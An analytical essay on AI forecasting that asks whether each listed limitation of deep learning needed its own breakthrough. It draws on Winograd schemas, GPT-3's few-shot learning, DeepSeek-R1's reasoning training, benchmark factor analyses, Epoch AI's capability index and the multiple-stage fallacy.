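Pessimists tended to treat each limitation as a sign of a missing insight, and rarely believed that more data and computing power would produce new skills. Optimists thought that researchers might already have all the fundamental ideas, and that abilities such as reasoning could emerge as systems grew. Some pessimists thought grammar, for example, needed something new, while optimists thought that deep learning could learn it or that intelligence did not require it. Language models have since settled this dispute in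 the optimists' favour.

Cremer chose interviewees for the variety of their arguments, so the study doesn't measure how common either view was. But it does show that specialists disagreed, before the evidence arrived, about whether each limitation needed its own breakthrough. A forecaster in early 2020 who counted 40 limitations as 40 missing breakthroughs was therefore taking one side of that disagreement.

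### Pronoun puzzles

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader seems to need some knowledge of objects and containers. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. His rules excluded sentences that a program could solve by checking which words often appear together. Random guessing between the two possible answers scores 50% on average.

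*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is partly a first-hand account, since Davis wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour. Marcus is also a co-author. At the only contest, in 2016, six systems tried 60 new pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most of the systems relied on knowledge that their builders had supplied for the published examples, and did no better than chance.

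Language models then took over. These are some of the scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected on the standard set of 273 sentences:

| System | Extra training for the puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | None | 70.7% |
| BERT (May 2019) | Similar pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa (November 2019) | A collection of about 44,000 similar sentences written by paid crowd workers | 90.1% |
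| GPT-3 (2020) | None | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored 92% on part of this set. The first system to pass 90% had been trained extensively for the task, but six months later GPT-3 scored nearly as high without such training. GPT-3 used much the same method as GPT-2, with more varied data and 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. By the rule, scaling up a general method solved the puzzles.

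Kocijan and colleagues wrote that they had been mistaken to assume that pronoun puzzles required common sense, and that common sense remained unsolved. Other researchers had found that language models trained on such puzzles did much worse after corrections for lenient scoring, accidental clues and leaks from the training data. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that engineers would beat the test with clever tricks and without any understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think events proved him right, but he was only half right, because GPT-3 had no tricks designed for this test.

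The gap in common sense also closed quickly. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and that GPT-4 answered it easily. LeCun had given a specific reason to think this gap needed its own insight, which was that the training data lacked the necessary information. But people's writing turned out to contain a lot of physics that nobody sets out to explain.

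Kocijan and colleagues also complained that common-sense reasoning was a rapidly shrinking fraction of AI research. If the common-sense gap closed while a falling share of the field worked on it, the gap probably did not need its own insight.

### Learning a task from a few examples

People can often pick up a new language task from one instruction or a couple of demonstrations. Language systems in 2019 typically needed thousands of labelled examples for each task, and developers had to adjust the system's parameters every time. Marcus had listed this need for data as a gap.

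In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3 only to predict text. They then gave it written tasks with no demonstrations, one, or many (typically 10 to 100), without changing its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score beat the best systems that were trained specifically for the task and also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 could also use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing a single definition.

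Predicting text can produce this ability because web pages are full of repeated patterns, such as a column of English words beside their French translations. A model that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the remaining lines better. Training therefore rewards learning a task from examples in the text, even though nobody specified any tasks.

Brown and colleagues did have the gap in mind. GPT-2 had shown the ability weakly, scoring only 4% on one set of questions, and they expected the ability to grow with size. They built GPT-3 to test that. They also trained a series of smaller models, and demonstrations generally helped the bigger ones more. But the change they made was in scale, so under the rule this counts as scaling, whatever their motive. The Median Group's count of insights could not include advances like this.

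GPT-3 closed only part of the gap. Brown and colleagues left open whether it was learning new tasks or recognising ones it had seen in training, and it still did badly on some tests of reading and inference. A model also loses what it picks up from a prompt once the prompt is gone. And before ten examples were enough, GPT-3 had to train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Step-by-step reasoning

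The premise that each gap needed its own insight holds up better here. Russell had asked for systems that manage their own thinking, and he expected the field to return to modular designs built on logic and probability. By 2022, researchers had found that asking a language model to write out intermediate steps improved its answers. But the model had never been trained to reason this way, and it often made mistakes in the steps.

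The new method was to let models practise on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released a model trained this way in 2024, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave a detailed public account. DeepSeek started from a large language model that had already finished its general training. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempted solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers, along with a required format, and ignored how the model had reached them. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others:

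A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here *r* is the reward for one attempt and *A* is its "advantage". The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four of the 16 attempts are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (leaving out the reward for format), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

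DeepSeek ran 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 problems in each. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each problem 16 times and the researchers took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%. The model's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work, reconsider and try other approaches. DeepSeek had given it no examples of how to do these things at this stage, though it had presumably seen plenty of worked solutions in its general training. (DeepSeek's finished product did get some examples, mainly because the first version wrote untidily and mixed English with Chinese.)

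This counts as a targeted insight under the rule because researchers were trying to improve reasoning, they changed the training method, and the same base model reasoned much worse without the change. But it isn't the insight Russell had described, because it involved no logic engine and no explicit calculation of which thoughts are worth having. DeepSeek's algorithm simplified a general algorithm from 2017 that developers already used to train language models on human feedback.

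This kind of training also depended on scale. 80,000 Hours notes that it did not seem to work before 2023, because models made too many mistakes to reach correct answers. Under the formula, if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from. A base model that gets 15.6% of attempts right will average two or three successes in 16, which is enough to start. Someone who had the idea in 2018 would probably have seen it fail and concluded that reasoning needed a different breakthrough.

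### The agents of late 2025

The premise was tested again in 2025, on the question of whether AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, could become useful. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July 2026 podcast episode, Wiblin describes how pessimistic people were in October 2025. A series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dominated discussion in the industry. Speakers in the interviews argued that AI could not do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, gained continual learning (the ability to keep learning on the job), learned the way animals do as they grow up, or received some other major design change. Another supposed blocker was the lack of a world model, an internal picture of how the world works that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, called agents "slop"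 and thought that getting them to work would take another decade.

Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In December, tens of thousands of programmers reported that they could hand it sizeable projects. Some posted whole games and apps that it had built in 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt. Two months after his dismissive remarks, Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin had been preparing a video on why experts' timelines were getting longer, and published it just as the mood reversed.

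Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or world models in those months. The best explanation he knew of was that scaling and reinforcement learning had worked again. Companies had put more data and computing power into their best models and had made training on coding tasks their top priority. As the models improved, they became less likely to make a mistake at any one step, until delegating a well-specified task to them was quicker than doing it yourself.

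Small improvements of this kind can make an agent suddenly useful. If each step of a 100-step task has a 2% chance of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the task, the agent succeeds 13% of the time (0.98^100). With a 0.5% chance of error per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative, but they fit Wiblin's other evidence. Epoch AI's index of general capability began rising two to three times faster when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and it continued at that rate through late 2025 without a leap.

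This evidence is limited because Wiblin relies on public information, and Anthropic could have had an important unpublished idea. Programmers' enthusiasm is also a poor measure of usefulness. In a 2025 study of earlier tools, experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. METR's measurements are better evidence that the improvement was real. Reliability was rightly listed as a blocker, since agents became useful when it improved, but it improved without an insight of its own.

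Continual learning is harder to judge. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Patel told Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that he could not hand over a real job to AI until it could learn on the job. His video editors gradually learn his tastes and his audience's. Language models scored about seven out of ten at picking clips from his transcripts, but he could not help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei answered that the lack of such learning was not holding coding agents back. Patel thought programming was a special case because the codebase serves as a written memory, and he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei saw the codebase as the reason coding agents were not held back, since a model can read it into its prompt and pick up what a new employee might take six months to learn.

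Both are right, but about different jobs. In programming, agents worked around their lack of continual learning without solving it. A forecast that all useful agents would need continual learning was wrong within months, but a forecast that replacing Patel's video editors would need it could still be right.

### Were the general methods the missing insights?

A defender of the lists can reply that transformers, learning from human feedback and reasoning training were all insights, and that adding computers alone did not turn the systems of 2016 into those of 2026. On this view, the lists were right that the field needed new ideas and wrong only about which ones.

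Amodei takes nearly the opposite view. In 2017 he wrote an internal document on what he called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", arguing that clever new techniques don't matter very much. He listed about seven things that do, including computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working as the system grows. He told Patel that he had seen little since then to contradict the hypothesis, and that reinforcement learning was now scaling just as text prediction had. His company's plans depend on the hypothesis being true, but it predates GPT-3 and has held up well. Some insight was still needed, because somebody had to think of predicting text as an objective, and later of rewarding correct answers.

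Better algorithms have also contributed a lot to what people loosely call scaling. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms make it go about three times further each year, for a combined twelvefold increase. On a logarithmic scale, which suits growth rates that multiply, the algorithms' share is log 3 / log 12, or 44%. They contributed about 80% as much as the extra computing power, which is within the range of 50–100% that Grace found in 2013. The defender is right that ideas were essential. But most of these improvements made training more efficient for every ability at once, so a list of missing abilities would not have included them.

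The reply supports the claim that progress needed insights, but not the claim that each gap needed its own. The counting argument depends on the second claim, because it uses the number of gaps to estimate the number of insights. If a few general ideas and a lot of scaling can explain most of the progress on language, common sense and programming, then ten more language tasks on a list would not have meant that human-level AI was any further away.

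It also weakens the case for a slow pace. 80,000 Hours observes that new drivers of progress have appeared every couple of years. The four insights in the earlier example took 40 years on average at one per decade, but would take eight at one every two years. That rate is probably too high, since people identify drivers in hindsight and forget the ideas that failed. But someone who counts human feedback and reasoning training as insights also has to account for how quickly they arrived.

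### What scaling has not closed

Some gaps have not yet closed. Wiblin lists learning efficiently from little data, generalising far beyond the training examples, having original insights and doing messy work in the real world.

Data efficiency is the best candidate for a gap that needs its own idea. Amodei conceded to Patel that models train on trillions of words and word fragments, far more than people see, and that this difference is a puzzle. He suspects it doesn't matter, because in his view training does some of what evolution did for people, who are not born as blank slates. Patel raised an objection drawn from an interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. A system with the core of human learning would not need specially built practice environments to learn Excel or a web browser, so the field may be scaling the wrong thing. Sutton is not hostile to scaling.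 His essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a classic argument for relying on computing power, and Amodei considers it basically the same as his own hypothesis. Scaling also can't close this gap directly, because it includes adding data. It can only help indirectly, as it did when larger models learned more from the examples in a prompt.

Models are getting better at messy work, by contrast, without any new idea aimed at it. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the best results rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. Its designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity and broadband, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000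 within two months. These results are from mid-2026, and models have improved since. It is unclear whether performance on messy work is catching up with performance on well-defined work or falling further behind, and Wiblin regards this as one of the most important unknowns in forecasting.

AI has progressed fastest on original insight. In July, Wiblin was unsure what to make of an AI result on a famous geometry problem, because the model had reached it by working methodically through the options rather than by a sudden leap. By October, according to 80,000 Hours, AI had solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, some of them decades old. If insight is a distinct ability, then evidently either the models have it or much of mathematics doesn't need it.

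An open gap is therefore only weak evidence of a missing idea. In 2019, learning from a few examples and step-by-step reasoning were both open problems, and they would have looked much the same on a list. Specialists were working directly on learning from a few examples, but it mostly needed a model about a hundred times larger. Step-by-step reasoning did need an idea, though a simpler one than most people expected.

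A forecaster can still use the premise by giving each item a probability of needing its own insight. If that probability is one in three for each of Russell's four items, the expected number of insights is 1.3 instead of four, and at one per decade the mean wait falls from 40 years to about 13. If it is one in two, the mean wait is 20 years. Both figures are too short in one respect, because they leave out the years of investment and construction that larger models take. The probabilities are also guesses, since three well-documented cases, one of which needed a targeted insight, are far too few to establish a rate.

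## Whether the gaps were separate

A few general methods closed several of the listed gaps within a few years of each other. That counts against the counting argument's second premise, that the gaps are separate. But gaps can be connected in several ways, and how they are connected greatly affects how long it takes to close them all.

Closing one gap can depend on closing another first. DeepSeek's reasoning training needed a model that could already solve some problems, so much of the language gap had to close before the reasoning gap could. Gaps can also share a cause. GPT-3's larger size improved its answers to both trivia questions and pronoun puzzles, although neither skill depends on the other.

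Gaps can also be equivalent, so that fully solving one would solve them all. Computer scientists used to call such problems "AI-complete", by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory, where an efficient solution to any one would give an efficient solution to every other. Understanding language was a popular candidate. To follow an ordinary conversation, a machine would need to know about physical objects, other people's motives and whatever else people talk about, so a machine that could do it would already have solved the other problems.

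In complexity theory the equivalence is a theorem, but in AI it was only an analogy. Machines now handle language well, but robots still can't get a person out of bed. Hernández-Orallo (2016) gave a reason to expect this sort of result when he pointed out in *AI Evaluation* that systems built for a particular task often do it well without anything like general intelligence. A weaker version of the idea has held up better. The methods that closed the language gap also brought machines much nearer to common sense, programming and mathematics, though a shared cause of progress doesn't make the problems equivalent.

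### Four gaps and three different waits

In the earlier example, four insights at ten years each took 40 years on average. That sum is right if each gap is a prerequisite of the next, or if researchers can work on only one at a time. Suppose instead that four teams work on the four gaps at once and none of them helps the others. The first success comes after 10/4 = 2.5 years on average, because any of the four teams might have it. The second takes another 10/3 years, with three teams still working, the third takes 10/2, and the last takes ten:

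10 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 21 years

If one discovery would close all four gaps, and that discovery takes ten years on average, the mean wait is just ten years.

| How the gaps close | Mean wait for 4 gaps | Chance that all 4 close within 10 years | Mean wait for 40 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 40 years | 2% | 400 years |
| Independently, in parallel | 21 years | 16% | 43 years |
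| All from one cause | 10 years | 63% | 10 years |

Even with the number of gaps fixed at four, assumptions about how they close change the mean wait by up to a factor of four and the chance of finishing within a decade by more than a factor of thirty. The last column uses 40 gaps because Cremer's experts named 40 limitations of deep learning. Going from four gaps to 40 adds 360 years to the mean wait if they close in sequence, about 22 if they close in parallel, and nothing if they share a cause.

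A critic of the lists has to show how the gaps are connected, not only that they are. Of the three cases, the wait is longest when the gaps form a chain of prerequisites and shortest when they share a cause.

### How closely test scores move together

If one cause improves many abilities, models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test problems) should also do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in people's scores on mental tests in 1904. The usual way to measure it is to find the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, that average accounts for this share of the variation:

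(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five in perfect agreement would give 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the figure for people is typically 40–60%.

It is higher for language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both found one dominant factor, as Krakauer did.

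| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Some of this agreement comes from pooling old models with new ones. If every AI company had separate mathematics and translation teams that never spoke, but each team improved its half of the product every year, scores in the two subjects would still correlate strongly across several years of models because both rose over time. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight-line trend over time to each test's scores and analysing how far each model was above or below it. The share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between the five tests remained positive. Models that scored above the trend on one test usually did so on the others.

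Some studies find more than one factor. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variation), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variation to one factor, but up to three factors stood out from random noise. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a similar comparison with random noise suggested five factors in the raw scores. Even Ilić and Gignac found that one factor fitted their data poorly, and they added a smaller second one.

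The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. *ADELE technical blog*, a post on measuring AI abilities, points out that factor analysis in psychology depended on decades of work to assemble tests covering most of human intelligence, and that nobody has done this for AI. An analysis can't detect an ability that none of its tests measures. The tests in these analyses are mostly written questions and programming problems, so none of the results above is evidence about gaps such as robot hands.

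Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as models specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a decline.

Krakauer's evidence for hidden specialisation is also weaker than it looks. After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to about zero across the five tests, which forces the average correlation to be near −1/4 whatever the models are like. The pairs that stayed positive are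 more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, so there seem to be at least two smaller clusters of ability.

### One number for every model

Epoch AI has gone furthest in treating capability as a single quantity. Its Capabilities Index, which grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula, which comes from educational testing:

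expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

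Because the formula assumes a single dimension, the evidence for one has to come from how well the index fits the data. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an index that combined 39 benchmarks predicted models' individual scores well. A separate analysis of the same data that did not assume a single dimension found one large component covering about half the variation, a second of borderline significance, and nothing else distinguishable from noise. Epoch AI also compared models' rankings across benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test, although Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such correlations.

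In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) recommends in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* because its estimates of uncertainty are better justified. The model's formula never produces a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI trims perfect scores to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on that choice. A gap of a few points between two leading models may therefore mean little, but the problem hardly affects the broader finding that scores rise together.

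Even with a single common factor, gaps would not all close at the same time. Epoch AI found that the best index score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, which is about 11 months of progress at that rate. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the same improvement takes about 35 points, or two and a half years, although the two benchmarks have the same estimated difficulty. Two gaps with the same single cause could therefore close more than a year apart, and an observer might mistake them for separate gaps.

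### Why scores move together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one, but they fund all of that work at once because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

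The difference matters to a forecaster because the deep world corresponds to the ten-year case in the example and the contingent world to the 21-year case. Neither resembles the 40-year case, so the scores are evidence against adding up waiting times under either explanation. In a contingent world, though, progress on a gap depends on somebody funding the work, so a gap that no developer works on could stay open indefinitely.

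Both possibilities have had support at different times. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, so people drawing up lists in 2018 had good reason to think that each ability would need separate work. Language models then began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks after training only to predict text, which suggested that many abilities could improve together. The second component in Epoch AI's data is modest evidence that abilities are partly separate. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step computer work but weaker at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if improving one ability improved all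 the rest.

### The gaps that are left

Correlations show whether the same models do best on different tests, but not how close those models are to human level on each one. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, to a standard that a paying client would accept. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also had the highest score of the three on Epoch AI's index, so the common factor does carry over to freelance work, but Fable 5 still failed about five out of six projects. The best agent completed only 2.5% of projects when the benchmark first appeared, so this gap is closing too, from a much lower starting point.

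Games show how uneven progress can be. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had gone from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty within six months. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had introduced a benchmark that uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with repeated play, and early results suggested that they struggle to learn from experience. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set an index record of 174, which was above the earlier trend according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But the same model fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees and scored zero on robot manipulation.

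Some of this unevenness arises because people notice benchmarks on which the best models fail. But the gaps still open probably also depend less on the common factor than the ones that have closed. As general capability rises, the gaps that depend on it most tend to close first, so those that remain are more often ones that depend on something else or are very difficult. In Epoch AI's data, the typical benchmark has a correlation of 0.90 with the index, but the lowest correlation is 0.46.

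A variation on the four-gap example shows how much one such item matters. Suppose a single cause closes three of the gaps and takes ten years on average, while the fourth gap has its own cause, which takes 30 years on average. The mean wait for both causes is 32.5 years, over three times the wait when one cause closed all four gaps. If the shared cause arrives early, a forecaster will see three gaps close at once and may expect the fourth to close soon, although the expected wait for it is still 30 years.

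This limits what anyone can infer from the rapid progress since 2020. It also doesn't show that the remaining gaps are independent. The gaps in learning on the job, learning from little data and coping with messy work could easily have a common cause of their own.

### Mapping the dependencies

A list of gaps would be more useful to a forecaster if it showed which gaps hold up others. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone 2024), a chapter first published as a paper in 2021, proposed a way to make such a list. Researchers would first ask experts what current methods can't do and turn each limitation into a milestone. They would then bring experts together to draw a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Finally, they would pick out the milestones that have many outgoing arrows or form a bottleneck, and watch them for early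 warning of rapid progress. These milestones are the "canaries" of the title, named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

If milestones take fixed times and people can work on them in parallel, the total wait is the time needed to complete the longest chain of prerequisites in the graph. Forty milestones of ten years each would take 400 years in a single chain, but 30 years if the longest chain had three milestones.

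Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on the 40 limitations from Cremer's interviews. They suggested, for example, that handling abstract concepts may be a prerequisite for reasoning about things that can't be observed, which in turn helps with reasoning about causes. Their three candidate canaries were:

- representations that keep separate things separate and track which value belongs to which role, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory;
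- flexible memory, which would unlock continual learning and the updating of old beliefs;
- positing unobservables, meaning the use of concepts such as number or intention that are not visible in a scene.

The two of them drew this graph without a panel of experts and offered it only as an illustration. They wrote that finding out how accurate the method is would require trying it and tracking its predictions.

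Developments since 2021 allow a rough check of the example. AI systems can now handle grammar and mathematical reasoning, but their flexible memory is still limited, so the capabilities that the first canary was supposed to unlock did not arrive together. The canary's value as a warning is also doubtful, because it is hard to observe whether a network has the right internal representations, and people noticed the progress in grammar and mathematics long before they could settle that question. Coding agents have worked around the limits on flexible memory, which had seemed to be a bottleneck for useful work.

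The example graph also left out shared causes, since its arrows ran only from one listed milestone to another. The method could have included them. Cremer and Whittlestone themselves cited the training of many-layered networks as an advance that led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. A graph drawn in 2021 with a node for "much larger language models", and arrows from it to many of the milestones, would have been a better forecast than most. But whoever drew it would have had to know that those arrows belonged there, and the experts disagreed about that.

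### Ten steps to under 1%

Dependence between steps also matters when forecasters multiply probabilities instead of adding years. In a contest entry, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, and Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. They broke the outcome into ten steps and gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it:

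| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
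| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The contest's judges had put the chance at between about 10% and 45%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The objection, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", is to the numbers people use. They forget to update on the success of the earlier steps, treat steps as compulsory when another route exists, and avoid probabilities near 100%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that someone unwilling to use such high probabilities can drive the probability of anything toward zero by splitting it into enough stages. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, but ten at 70% give 3% and ten at 50% give 0.1%.

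Updating on earlier steps makes the biggest difference when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that scaling works well. If it does, each of four gaps has a 90% chance of closing by some date, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Any one gap alone has a 50% chance of closing, and multiplying four 50% chances together gives 6%. But if the first gap closes, scaling is probably working, so the second has an 82% chance, the third 89% and the fourth 90%. Multiplying these by the first gap's 50% gives 33%, more than five times as high.

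Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They admitted that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and asked whether theirs was fair. They replied that conditioning on the earlier steps had greatly changed several of their estimates. For example, a world on track for such AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster, but it would also face a higher risk of war and of strict regulation. They also said their steps allowed for alternative routes, because the steps were generic and assumed no particular algorithm. They firmly assumed only that the AI would run on silicon transistors from expensive factories.

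The reply on alternative routes is fairly convincing. It's harder to judge whether they conditioned each step enough on the earlier ones. Their lowest figure, 16%, comes from comparing hardware trends with the computation an AGI might need. That quantity is so uncertain that they allowed it to be up to 10,000 times above or below their estimate for the brain, with a 20% chance that it fell outside that range. If researchers have found the algorithms by 2043, that is evidence that the requirement is toward the lower end, since people can rarely develop and test a system that is far too expensive to run. Success at the first step should therefore raise the probability of the third. jefftk, whose breakdown of the odds for cryonics was Yudkowsky's chief bad example, granted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that people can misuse the method. That is a fair description of the problem, because the list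 of probabilities doesn't show whether the forecaster has used the method properly.

The estimate can't be scored before 2043, and it depends less on missing insights than it first appears to. Only the first two steps are gaps in AI's cognitive abilities. Setting both to 100% raises the estimate from 0.4% to just 1.7%. Leaving out the robot step as well, since human-level AI here means cognitive work, raises it to 2.8%. The remaining pessimism is about cost, manufacturing and politics, so even closing all the cognitive gaps would refute only a small part of the forecast.

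### How many times the lists were wrong

Nine of the 11 items from Russell and Brooks have at least partly closed. It is tempting to count them as nine separate failures of the counting argument, but they are not independent. Statisticians use a simple formula for how many independent observations a set of *n* correlated ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.7, close to what Krakauer found between tests after removing the time trend, the nine items amount to about 1.4 independent observations. This is only a rough guide, because a correlation between test scores is not the same as a correlation between the dates on which gaps close. Still, the record is much closer to one large surprise than to nine. Brooks was right about the items that need a skilled hand, which belong to a largely separate observation.

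On the generous scoring of Russell's list, all four gaps closed within seven years. At a pace of one insight per decade, the chance of this was 0.6% if the gaps had to close in sequence, 6% if they closed independently in parallel, and 50% if one cause closed them all. The result is therefore more than 80 times as likely under a shared cause as under a sequence. A forecaster who expected one major advance per decade may have been right about the pace, but was wrong to assume that each advance would close only one gap.

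## Whether a list can be complete

A forecaster could know exactly how the listed gaps depend on one another and still get the date wrong because of something that isn't on the list. An unlisted gap, which is an obstacle nobody had named when the author drew up the list, makes the wait longer. An unlisted route, which is a way to the goal that the author did not foresee, makes the wait shorter by closing or bypassing some of the listed gaps.

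Russell, Brooks and Marcus did not list language models as a route to AI progress. A smaller unlisted route appeared in late 2025, when coding agents worked around their lack of continual learning by reading the codebase.

A list that leaves out some gaps can still support the claim that human-level AI is not near, as long as one gap on it must be closed first and will take a long time to close. But the claim can fail if the list overlooks a way to reach human-level AI without closing that gap.

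### Omissions in the four-gap example

In the original example, with four insights found one after another, one unlisted gap of the same size raises the mean wait from 40 years to 50. If separate teams work on the gaps in parallel, a fifth gap raises the mean wait only from about 21 years to 23.

Now suppose there is an unlisted route, a single discovery that would make all four insights unnecessary. It takes 40 years on average, so it is no quicker than the listed path. But human-level AI arrives as soon as either path is finished. In any given year, the next listed insight is four times as likely to turn up as the unlisted discovery (1/10 against 1/40), so each new discovery has an 80% chance of being a listed insight. The chance that all four listed insights come first is 0.8⁴, or 41%, which leaves a 59% chance that the unlisted route wins. At 1/40 per year, it takes an average of 59%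 of 40 years of searching to build up that chance:

mean wait = 40 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 24 years

| What the list leaves out | Mean wait | Chance of human-level AI within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 years | 2% |
| One gap | 50 years | 0.4% |
| One route | 24 years | 24% |
| One gap, and a route that avoids it | 27 years | 22% |
| One gap, and a route that still needs it closed | 34 years | 9% |

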